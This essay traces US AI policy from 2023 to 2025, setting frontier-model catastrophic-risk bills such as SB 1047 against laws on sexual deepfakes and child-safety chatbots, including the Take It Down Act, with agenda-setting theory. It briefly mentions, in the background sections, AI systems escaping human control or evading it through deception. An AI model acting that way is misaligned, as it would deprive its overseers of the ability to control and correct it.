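# The shift in AI policy from catastrophic risk to harms that had already occurred

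## Background: catastrophic risk on the policy agenda, 2023 to early 2025

Artificial intelligence became an urgent subject for lawmakers in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Much of the early discussion was about catastrophic risk, the risk that an AI system causes or enables mass death or very large damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, running a large cyberattack or escaping human control. Two years later, the AI laws that passed most easily in the United States dealt with other problems, mainly sexual deepfakes and chatbots that talk to children. A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The injuries in these cases are materialized harms, meaning that identifiable people have already suffered them, whereas catastrophic risk is a forecast.

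### What counts as a frontier model, and as a catastrophe

Concern about catastrophic risk centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, especially for models that nobody has trained yet, so lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations (single steps such as multiplying two numbers), which originated in an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. No model publicly known that year had exceeded it. American bills have since added tests of training cost or company revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

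SB 53, a later California law on frontier models, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The European Union's rules are broader and include violations of rights and harm to the environment, according to CSIS. One teenager's suicide or a $25 million theft falls far below the American thresholds, so a law limited to catastrophic risk does little for the victims of deepfakes or chatbots. Legislators have had to choose between catastrophic risk and these other harms or find time for both.

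### The agenda of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the prize-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). More than 350 people signed it, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

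At a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the government might license and test models above some threshold of capability (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). On 25 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the same subcommittee a more specific forecast. His company had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. He testified that existing models could supply some of the knowledge missing from textbooks and search engines, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces. At the same hearing, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, spoke of possible human extinction and called for a new regulatory agency (transcript also titled *Oversight of A.I.*,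 2024). Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) described alarm in both parties.

That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums". Axios (2023) gave the title of the eighth as "Risk, Alignment & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", and Schumer used the same language in his floor remarks that day, which Senate Democrats published. The Senate AI Working Group's later policy roadmap listed the session as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". The change of title is weak evidence of a change in emphasis, but the forums had produced little other public material. At the end of the year, Axios (2023) judged that Congress's plans for handling AI were hardly clearer than they had been six months earlier.

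President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, created a category of "dual-use foundation model". It covered large general models that could automate powerful cyberattacks, evade human control through deception, or make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers had to give the government the results of their safety tests and details of how they protected the trained model from theft. Until officials set a different threshold, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. On 1 November, the United Kingdom opened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration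 that acknowledged AI's potential for catastrophic harm.

Catastrophic risk was prominent in 2023, but policymakers also discussed more immediate harms. Blumenthal opened the May Senate hearing by playing a clone of his own voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. He then listed harms that people had already seen, including impersonation fraud, voice cloning, deepfakes and the harassment of women, and blamed Congress's failure to regulate social media for the dangers children faced online. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who testified at the hearing, described a chatbot that seemed to have played a part in a person's suicide, and another system that had coached a supposed 13-year-old on lying to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Senate Judiciary Committee, said it had unanimously approved each of four bills on the online abuse of children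 the week before. In July the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, listed workers, kids, consumers and national security as his priorities for AI legislation. Biden's order also mentions fraud in its opening paragraph.

In these records, worries about catastrophe and worries about children appear at the same time, rather than in 2023 and 2025 respectively. How far each advanced on the policy agenda changed afterwards.

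### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) calls it the first bill at either the state or national level to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, along with some expensive modified versions of them. Its target was "critical harm". That meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it; or something of comparable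 gravity. Developers would have had to:

- secure the model against theft and misuse, and build in the ability to shut it down completely, before starting to train it
- write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol, with tests for critical harm
- keep the model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours
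- leave employees free to take safety concerns to the state

Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were and whether those customers meant to train a covered model. The attorney general could have sought a penalty for any violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that imminently threatened public safety. The penalty was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million, in addition to damages.

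Hinton, Bengio and the Center for AI Safety backed the bill. Wiener argued for acting before harms occurred. "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen," he said, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that opponents disliked the new liability, feared that the shutdown duty would hurt developers who release their models for anyone to download and modify, and saw the customer checks as surveillance. They also report a complaint that the computing threshold was rigid and would go out of date. That complaint applies less to the version that passed, which required a state agency to revise the figure every year from 2027. However, the $100 million floor would have stayed, so the bill would still not have covered a dangerous model that cost less.

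Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His first objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where and how people used a model, and so put strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

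The second objection reflects a real disagreement about where the danger lies. Regulating by use makes sense when the danger comes from the use, as when a bank or hospital lets software make decisions about people. But a model that can explain how to culture a pathogen has that ability in every setting, including low-risk ones. Newsom did not resolve this disagreement, but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only approach might well be warranted.

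In the same message, Newsom pointed to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI that he had signed in the previous 30 days. The legislature had sent him 38 AI bills that session, and a law on deepfake nudes was among the first eight he signed, according to the law firm Pillsbury. No politician in this period came much closer to comparing the two kinds of harm and choosing between them, but Newsom never argued that deepfakes mattered more. He asked for evidence, and there will always be more of it for harms that have already happened. A later California State Assembly analysis quotes a description of the resulting dilemma, in which measures based on thin evidence may turn out useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave no time to act.

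When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their report came out in June 2025, and a lighter successor to SB 1047 became law that September.

### Washington and Paris, early 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as he later notified Congress in *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025). He could do this alone because Congress had never enacted Biden's reporting duties. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register (2025), which treated earlier AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and made "global AI dominance" the national aim. It directed officials to review all agency actions taken under the Biden order and to suspend, revise or rescind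 any that conflicted with that aim.

The reasons given in the January 2025 order are leadership, competitiveness, national security and freedom from "ideological bias". Children, deepfakes and fraud are not among them, and nothing in the order suggests that catastrophic risk fell down the federal agenda because of concern for other victims of AI.

International attention also moved away from safety in the same weeks. The successor to the Bletchley meeting, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February, dropped "safety" from its name and was called the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the closing statement. Both governments also removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes that year. CSIS treats these changes as a single move from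 safety and governance towards investment and adoption, but finds that state bills kept the substance of frontier safety.

### How a bill becomes law, and why the states led

A federal bill normally goes through a committee, passes the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical form by majority vote, and then needs the president's signature. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, which usually requires support from both parties.

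State bills follow a similar path, ending with the governor, and can move quickly. According to FastDemocracy's record, Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on 7 February 2024. The state Senate passed it on 21 May and the Assembly on 28 August. The Senate accepted the amended text a day later, and the governor vetoed the bill within a month. The record lists 48 Assembly members in favour, six short of the 54 needed to override a veto. Most states have no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote rule, and in many of them one party holds both chambers and the governorship.

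Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called preemption. A federal statute can do this expressly, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one. A federal law can also set a minimum that states may exceed. SB 1047 included a clause that made it yield to federal law where the two conflicted. In 2024 there was no federal AI statute for it to yield to, which is largely why states became the main makers of AI law. A House proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years failed in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it.

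State legislators introduced nearly 700 AI bills in 2024, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025). California had outsized influence because, by Newsom's count, 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based there. Brookings also suggests that other states learned to target particular harms after the vetoes of SB 1047 and of a broad Virginia bill on algorithmic discrimination. By May 2025, more than half of the states had passed laws on deepfakes and other digital replicas. Brookings may be right, but the lesson is as much about avoiding broad bills as about avoiding catastrophic risk, since the Virginia bill did not address catastrophic risk.

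### The harms that drew the new laws

While frontier rules stalled, these cases reached the public:

- **October 2023:** Girls at high schools in Texas and New Jersey learned that classmates had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them.
- **January 2024:** Sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across the social network X.
- **February 2024:** Hong Kong police disclosed that a company employee had paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues.
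- **October 2024:** A Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son that February.
- **May 2025:** Trump signed the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones.
- **August 2025:** The parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April sued OpenAI.

The school cases, the Swift images and the Hong Kong fraud all came before Newsom's veto, so they could in principle have drawn attention away from SB 1047. But the federal retreat from frontier safety was under way before the Take It Down Act passed and before the suit against OpenAI. The order of events therefore doesn't show whether these harms replaced catastrophic risk on the policy agenda or helped keep it there.

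## Theory: why visible harms move lawmakers, and four explanations of the shift

Sexual deepfakes and suicides linked to chatbots may have pushed catastrophic risk off the agenda, kept it there in another form, or gained attention for unrelated reasons. Choosing between these explanations requires an account of how problems reach lawmakers. Political scientists have studied that question for half a century, mostly using examples such as pollution, transport and natural disasters. Their theories explain responses to harms with known victims much better than responses to forecasts.

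### Scarce attention

Lawmakers have too little time and staff to weigh every problem that might deserve a law. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones based their theory of punctuated equilibrium on this limit. It holds that most policies barely change for years, because few people besides specialists pay attention to them, and then change abruptly when attention shifts. So a predicted harm can stay among specialists for a long time and then reach Congress within months, roughly as AI catastrophe did in 2023. A court ruling or an injury to a named person can also shift attention. But limited attention alone doesn't show that one AI problem crowds out another, because a hearing on chatbots might replace one on farm subsidies rather than one on bioweapons.

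Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described how public attention to a problem rises and fades, in five stages:

1. Some experts or interest groups worry about a bad condition, but the public has hardly noticed it.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which also expects government to solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements behind the harm.
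4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored. By then another issue is usually entering the stage of alarm.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though the agencies and programmes that it inspired tend to survive.

Downs thought a problem was likely to follow this course if most people did not suffer from it, if its causes also benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not exciting or had stopped being so. Deepfakes and chatbots fit the first two conditions well, because their victims are a small share of the population, while many people enjoy the products and companies profit from them. The theory predicts that concern about these harms will surge and then decline. Catastrophic risk fits badly, because a forecast harm has no sufferers yet. The alarm of 2023 followed a new product and warnings from some of the people building such products.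 One stage does match, since much of the fight over SB 1047 was about what the bill would cost developers.

Downs's account could support quite different explanations of the shift. In his fourth stage, a newer issue displaces an older one, as child safety would have displaced catastrophic risk. But he also wrote that a faded problem can come back when "important aspects of it may become attached to some other problem" that has become dominant, which in this case could be child safety.

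Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on 2,071 cases in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity after the peak was on average 66 percent higher than before it. The comparison is rough, since for a 1940s peak "before" meant only 1933 to 1939, and counts by decade are of little use for studying a change that took two years. Still, it shows why later activity should be compared with the period before a peak as well as with the peak itself. Catastrophic risk may look neglected in 2025 compared with 2023, but before 2024 no American legislature had considered a bill devoted to extreme risks from frontier models.

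### Windows and ready-made solutions

John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* is the standard work on the subject, asked why a problem that has everyone's attention so often produces no law. As *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains, he argued that problems, solutions and politics develop in separate "streams", and that major change needs all three to meet during a brief window of opportunity. Attention moves on faster than anyone can write a good law from scratch, so the solution usually has to exist already. Kingdon wrote that advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Most proposals also have to become cheaper and more widely acceptable before they pass, a process he called softening.

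This means lawmakers can pass a law against a predicted harm without a disaster happening first. The lighter successor to SB 1047 became law this way in 2025. Its supporters had a text ready, opponents had made their objections clear, and the governor had already agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe.

When a harm has a named victim, such as a teenager who died by suicide, nobody has to persuade legislators that it is a problem, so more depends on which solutions are already available. A legislator might take age checks from the long fight over social media, or safety audits from the fight over SB 1047. The American system also lets people attach their preferred solution to a bill that is already moving, so advocates of frontier rules have a reason to take an interest in child-safety bills even if children were never their main concern.

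Kingdon's account of what happens next is less helpful. As summarised by Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, he says a window can close when people think the problem is fixed or when the crisis has passed. SuperSummary's study guide to *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* also covers his idea of spillover, in which success in one area makes change easier in a neighbouring one. A chatbot law could therefore end lawmakers' interest in AI safety or make the next AI law easier to pass, and it is hard to know which in advance. Cairney and Zahariadis see this looseness as a general difficulty with the model. They cite a count of 311 serious applications of it between 2000 and 2014, but ask whether researchers can turn its metaphors into claims precise enough to test.

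### Events with victims

Political scientists call a sudden, visible harm that moves a problem up the agenda a focusing event. Thomas Birkland defined the term more strictly, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a paper on COVID-19 that he co-wrote, restates his definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, its harm falls on a definable place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. An event that only reveals the possibility of future harm also counts, so a near miss with a frontier model could in principle draw lawmakers' attention to catastrophic risk, as an oil spill draws it to shipping rules.

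Without such an event, a forecast harm depends on indicators to reach the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues use this term for statistics and other measures that build up over time. New diseases usually reach the agenda this way. Amodei's 2023 testimony about what AI models could and could not yet contribute to a biological attack was one such indicator. Indicators can put a harm on the agenda quickly if they accumulate fast enough, as they did in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, but people have to trust the measurements.

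The chatbot suicides fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event with one oddity: for policy, the event was the lawsuit more than the death. The Florida death became a national story about eight months after it happened, and the California death about four months after, when parents sued. DeLeo and colleagues also report that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, whereas repeated experience of the same problem does. That would explain a delay between the first case and the first law even if lawmakers were not busy with something else.

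Attention also doesn't reliably lead to law. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get a great deal of attention but seldom change policy, because the subject is so divisive that each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as a separate step, in which government formally selects one of several competing ideas. Protecting children from chatbots divides the American parties much less than guns do, so attention to it should be more likely to produce legislation, as it did after the oil spill.

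Interest groups also compete over what an event means. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most natural disasters and industrial accidents change the dominant issues in their policy area and can mobilise interest groups, which then often try to widen the issue or contain it. After a suicide linked to a chatbot, a group that wants to widen the issue will argue that companies release AI systems without adequate testing, while one that wants to contain it will talk about parental controls.

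Psychologists have studied a narrower question, whether people do more for a particular person than for a statistic. The economist Thomas Schelling drew this distinction in 1968, and later experiments typically compared donations to one named child with donations to a larger, anonymous group. The named child tends to get more, but the average effect is small, and giving a few dollars is very different from voting for a bill. Even so, the research is consistent with Birkland's. Future victims of an AI catastrophe are at a particular disadvantage because they can't yet be named or even counted.

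### Four explanations and what each predicts

These theories suggest four explanations for the change in AI policy between 2023 and 2025.

- Displacement: attention to materialized harms reduced the attention given to catastrophic risk.
- Rechannelling: the people, money or legal tools of frontier-risk policy carried on through child safety.
- Separate growth: child-safety AI laws grew out of earlier fights over social media and would have come whatever happened in the debate on catastrophic risk.
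- Substitution: companies accepted narrow child-safety rules in order to relieve pressure for broader ones.

| | Frontier bills | Frontier-risk groups | Wording of child-safety laws | Company lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Displacement** | Lose sponsors, hearings and votes as child-safety bills gain them | Lose access to lawmakers or change subject | Narrow, with no duties specific to frontier models | No particular pattern |
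| **Rechannelling** | Continue, some of them merged with child-safety bills | Help to draft, fund or promote child-safety bills | Audits, risk assessments and incident reports taken from frontier bills | Efforts to remove the broad duties |
| **Separate growth** | Rise and fall for their own reasons | Play little part in child-safety bills | Age checks and parental controls taken from social media bills | The same arguments as against social media rules |
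| **Substitution** | Meet stiffer opposition as narrow rules advance | Resist narrow rules or demand more | Close to what companies already do or have promised | Support for narrow rules tied to opposition to broad ones |

Much of the obvious evidence fits more than one of these explanations. A fall in the number of frontier bills fits displacement and substitution, and it also fits separate growth if something else caused the fall, such as the SB 1047 veto or the change of president. Narrow wording fits every explanation except rechannelling. An audit requirement in a child-safety law is weaker evidence of rechannelling than it looks, because a legislator could have taken the idea from the safety tests that governments have long required for ordinary products.

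Lobbying is especially easy to misread, because a company facing lawsuits from grieving parents has good reasons to accept rules on children whether or not it cares about frontier bills. Substitution requires a link between the two positions, such as an offer to accept child-safety rules if Congress also preempts state laws on frontier models. The best evidence of displacement would be a committee or sponsor dropping a frontier bill to make room for a child-safety one. Drafting histories and funding records can show rechannelling more directly than the final text of a law.

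More than one explanation may be right. A deepfake law could have developed separately while frontier-risk groups shaped a chatbot law, and companies could have tried substitution and failed.

### The distraction argument and its reversal

Critics made the reverse of the displacement argument earlier, in 2023, when they said that talk of human extinction distracted people from harms AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs their argument from sources including a *Nature* editorial and remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, so the paper comes from one side of the dispute, but it sets out each premise clearly enough for a reader to disagree with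 it.

The argument's first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects. The authors doubt all of them:

- It increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation. Executives are prominent, but the authors put this down to the power they already had. They add that the tobacco and energy industries usually played risks down.
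- It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future. The authors find little evidence of this, and note that Google took an image generator offline when its inaccurate pictures caused embarrassment.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future AI. Newsom did roughly the opposite in 2024, when he signed deepfake bills and vetoed SB 1047.

The second premise is that these effects would amount to distraction. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention is not always zero-sum, and that a risk as broad as extinction can draw attention to other risks. They concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing about loss of control.

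Their evidence has a gap because deepfake laws passed while people were talking about extinction, but nobody knows how many would have passed otherwise. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, say it is contested whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They cite an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, who found that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about present harms. Freire and colleagues consider the effect on institutions, funding and regulators still open.

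One can also reverse the argument and claim that talk of child safety distracts from catastrophe. The claim about hype and investment then fails, because lawsuits over dead teenagers do not attract investors to AI. The claim about executives mostly fails too, because parents and child-safety groups have the moral authority in a debate about children, and the companies are defendants. Only the point about executives preferring self-regulation still holds, since a company can respond to a scandal with promises of its own.

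The claim that companies steer the discussion is more plausible in reverse, since a company might well prefer a debate about parental controls to one about whether it should release a model at all. This reversed claim, the substitution hypothesis, needs evidence about what companies lobbied for. The claim about politicians holds up best, at least as a description, because the AI laws that passed most easily by 2025 concerned present harms. It is much weaker as a causal explanation, because Trump's stated reasons for dropping Biden's policy had nothing to do with children.

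The remaining premise, that attention is zero-sum, is no stronger when the argument is reversed. Anyone who dismissed the 2023 complaint by saying that lawmakers can handle two subjects at once has to explain why they couldn't in 2025. A partial answer is that present harms produce new victims and headlines without any effort by advocates, who have to keep making the case for a forecast. If attention does run short, lawmakers are more likely to neglect the forecast.

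A different reply is that addressing some present harms also reduces the risk of catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that some effects of existing AI make an existential catastrophe more likely, or make people less able to respond to one. An AI arms race between states, for example, could discourage safety precautions and raise the chance of war. But their analysis centres on power and information security, and does not easily extend to fake nudes or companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. A law against either could be well worth having without reducing the risk from biological weapons.

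### Arguments over strategy in 2025

After the parents of the 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI in August 2025, people who wanted broader AI rules had to decide how to respond to the sudden interest in child safety. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued against settling for narrow measures such as age gates and special modes for minors (Leicht, in *AI & Child Safety*). He expected these measures to fail, as he thinks similar limits on social media, pornography and gambling have. Children lie about their age or move to less careful services. When Britain's Online Safety Act took effect, downloads of VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose sharply.

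Leicht's larger worry was that narrow rules would use up the political momentum that could have produced something better, at a time when the parties had not yet taken fixed positions on AI. Companies had reason to encourage narrow rules. OpenAI had already announced parental controls and a plan to detect users' ages, and Leicht suspected it of lobbying for similar rules. He cited no documents, so his suspicion is more a statement of the substitution hypothesis than evidence for it.

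Kingdon's theory supports part of this, since a window can close once people think they have fixed the problem. Birkland's work suggests an objection. If narrow rules don't work, there will be more deaths and lawsuits, and repeated events open windows. Leicht makes a point, for a different purpose, that could answer this objection. Once a law requires age checks, a company can say that its system worked and that the child or the parents got round it. Each new case would then look like a family's failure and put less pressure on lawmakers. Which effect is stronger probably depends mainly on whether juries and legislators would accept that excuse, which is an empirical question.

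Kingdon's theory also points to a weakness in Leicht's plan. Leicht favoured licensed private regulators that would compete to meet safety goals set by government, but he admitted that he didn't know exactly which policy the window should produce. People with a finished proposal are better placed to use a window, and the supporters of age checks had one. Leicht's broader question was also mainly about the effect of persuasive AI systems on their users' autonomy, and he recommended private governance more for near-term harms than for long-term risks. So even if lawmakers had followed his advice, they might not have passed anything on bioweapons or loss of control.

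Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024, told the AI news site Transformer that he was glad policymakers were taking child safety seriously but feared "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways" (*Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*). The article was more hopeful than he was. Brundage preferred federal requirements for transparency and auditing at frontier companies, with risks to children as one part of a larger framework.

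Brundage's framework is a tidier design for regulation, but the theories predict a patchwork. Events happen one at a time, each with its own victims, and legislators respond to the latest one with whatever solution is available. The framework would need a broad majority in Congress to agree on many risks at once, including some that have not yet hurt anyone. A patchwork may eventually help create that majority, since companies that face many different state laws have more reason to want a single federal law, though they would also have more reason to ask for a weak one.

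Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer of the children's media group Common Sense Media, told Transformer that the focus on children "has caused safety to become a conversation in AI", whereas earlier talk had been about beating China. This is wrong for the period as a whole, because safety dominated the discussion in 2023, but it is more convincing for 2025, after the Trump order and the Paris summit. Downs's idea that a faded problem can become attached to a newer one fits this quite well, although renewed talk about safety need not mean renewed talk about catastrophe.

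AB 1064, the California bill that Common Sense Media supported, is a better test of whether concern for child safety can lead to broader AI rules. Its original version would have required AI developers to put their products through a safety audit. Weiss compared this to testing a car seat before selling it, and thought the benefits would extend beyond children. The article in Transformer suggested that such testing, applied widely, could also help with weapons risks and loss of control. The audit is close to what SB 1047 would have required, but Weiss's analogy shows how a child-safety group can arrive at such a rule through product safety rather than the debate over frontier AI.

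By the time AB 1064 reached the governor, legislators had weakened it to a version that Weiss called "watered-down". Newsom still vetoed it in October 2025, saying it was so broad that it might amount to banning minors from using the products. Only weeks earlier, he had signed a softened frontier law with no named victims, the successor to SB 1047. The two decisions fit poorly with a simple account of displacement and with the hope that broad rules will pass more easily if they are about children.

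## Deepfake pornography and the Take It Down Act

Congress passed no law on frontier models in 2024 or 2025, but it did pass the Take It Down Act, which outlaws publishing intimate images without consent, including sexual deepfakes, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. The Act's main sponsor, the Republican senator Ted Cruz, openly preferred it to laws based on catastrophic risk. That makes the Act a likely example of existing harms displacing catastrophic risk in Washington, if that happened at all, though his preference explains little about how the bill became law.

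### Aledo, Westfield and Taylor Swift

On 2 October 2023 Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, woke to messages from a friend saying that nude pictures of her were on social media. A classmate had used an AI app to turn Instagram photos of her and her friends into nudes, then sent them out from several Snapchat accounts. Berry and her mother, Anna McAdams, gave this account at a June 2024 hearing, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Take It Down* (2025). The boy got probation for a misdemeanour. The school board told the family that its code of conduct did not cover AI. Snapchat did not respond to the parents' requests or to a warrant from the sheriff, and the pictures stayed up for eight and a half months, until Senator Ted Cruz's staff reached the company.

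On 20 October Francesca Mani, also 14, found out that classmates in Westfield, New Jersey, had made AI nudes of her and other girls. She never saw the pictures. She said at the same hearing that the lack of any law or school policy had made her feel powerless and angry. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, only 5 percent of teachers said their school gave victims resources to help get images taken down, according to K-12 Dive (2025).

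The Take It Down Act grew out of the Aledo case. Chow (2025), in *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse*, reports that Berry's mother, McAdams, approached Cruz's office, which then drafted the bill. The fake images of Taylor Swift that spread across X in January 2024 reached far more people, but they did more to advance a rival proposal, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. The Democrat Richard Durbin introduced that bill in the Senate within days of the images' spread. In the debate over Cruz's bill, Swift was mainly a point of contrast. McAdams told the hearing that the pictures would have come down at once if her daughter had been Taylor Swift.

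Neither girl cited catastrophic risk in arguing for a law. Mani made a point of praising AI's uses in health care and science.

### The first bill, 2024

Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar led a group of 14 senators, seven from each party, that introduced the bill in June 2024. At a hearing on AI and privacy the following month, Cruz accused the Biden administration of relying on "hysterical, doomsday prophecies" to justify European-style regulation, and offered the bill as "a tailored solution to a real problem", according to remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee. Later in July, when the committee met to vote on a batch of AI bills, he dismissed the existential dangers as "all theoretical", since nobody had seen AI do such damage. In his view, AI companies were exaggerating the danger to win rules that would protect them from competitors. He did accept that Congress could already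 guard against some risks, and in remarks the committee published, he gave sexual deepfakes and weaknesses in cybersecurity as examples.

This is the most direct comparison a sponsor of the Act made between the two kinds of harm, and the best evidence for displacement in the Act's history. Cruz used a harm that already had victims as a reason to reject laws about one that had none. In the same speeches, however, he also rejected rules on bias and disinformation, which had already caused harm. He objected to broad regulation of any kind, and presumably would have done so without a deepfake bill. The bill gave him an AI law he could support while opposing the others. Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* finds the same pattern in his later proposals, in which he sought to deal quickly with the most visible harms while resisting further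 layers of rules.

The Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously. Cruz then asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that needs no recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Cory Booker, a Democrat from Mani's state, was the only senator to object, and he gave no reason, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn' Blocked*. The Senate had already passed Klobuchar's SHIELD Act, a similar bill without the deepfake offences or the removal duty. Cruz complained about the objection, saying he had copied the wording Booker negotiated for that bill. Mani said publicly that Booker had failed her. The Senate passed the Take It Down Act unanimously in December.

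Congressional leaders put the Take It Down Act into a 1,547-page stopgap spending bill, unveiled on 17 December, which collapsed after Elon Musk and President-elect Trump attacked it. Measures on chip supply chains and on American investment in Chinese technology were lost with it, according to Axios' *Tech measures in limbo after CR collapse* (2024). The replacement spending bill left all of them out, and the House did not vote on the Act separately, although Cruz urged it to. The first attempt to pass the Act therefore failed because of a fight over government spending, not a dispute over deepfakes or any other AI risk.

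### Passage in 2025

Cruz became chairman of the Commerce Committee in January 2025 and reintroduced the bill as one of his first acts. The Senate passed it again, unanimously, in February. By then his staff had persuaded Snapchat and Meta to support it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that works on AI, told Chow that companies could accept the bill because it did not change Section 230, the provision of the Communications Act that protects websites from most civil liability for what their users post. The bill relied instead on the consumer-protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

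Gandhi's explanation concerns liability for users' posts, so it doesn't support the substitution hypothesis. He did not suggest that Meta or Snapchat hoped to avoid rules on frontier models in return. Snapchat also had to answer for an embarrassing case.

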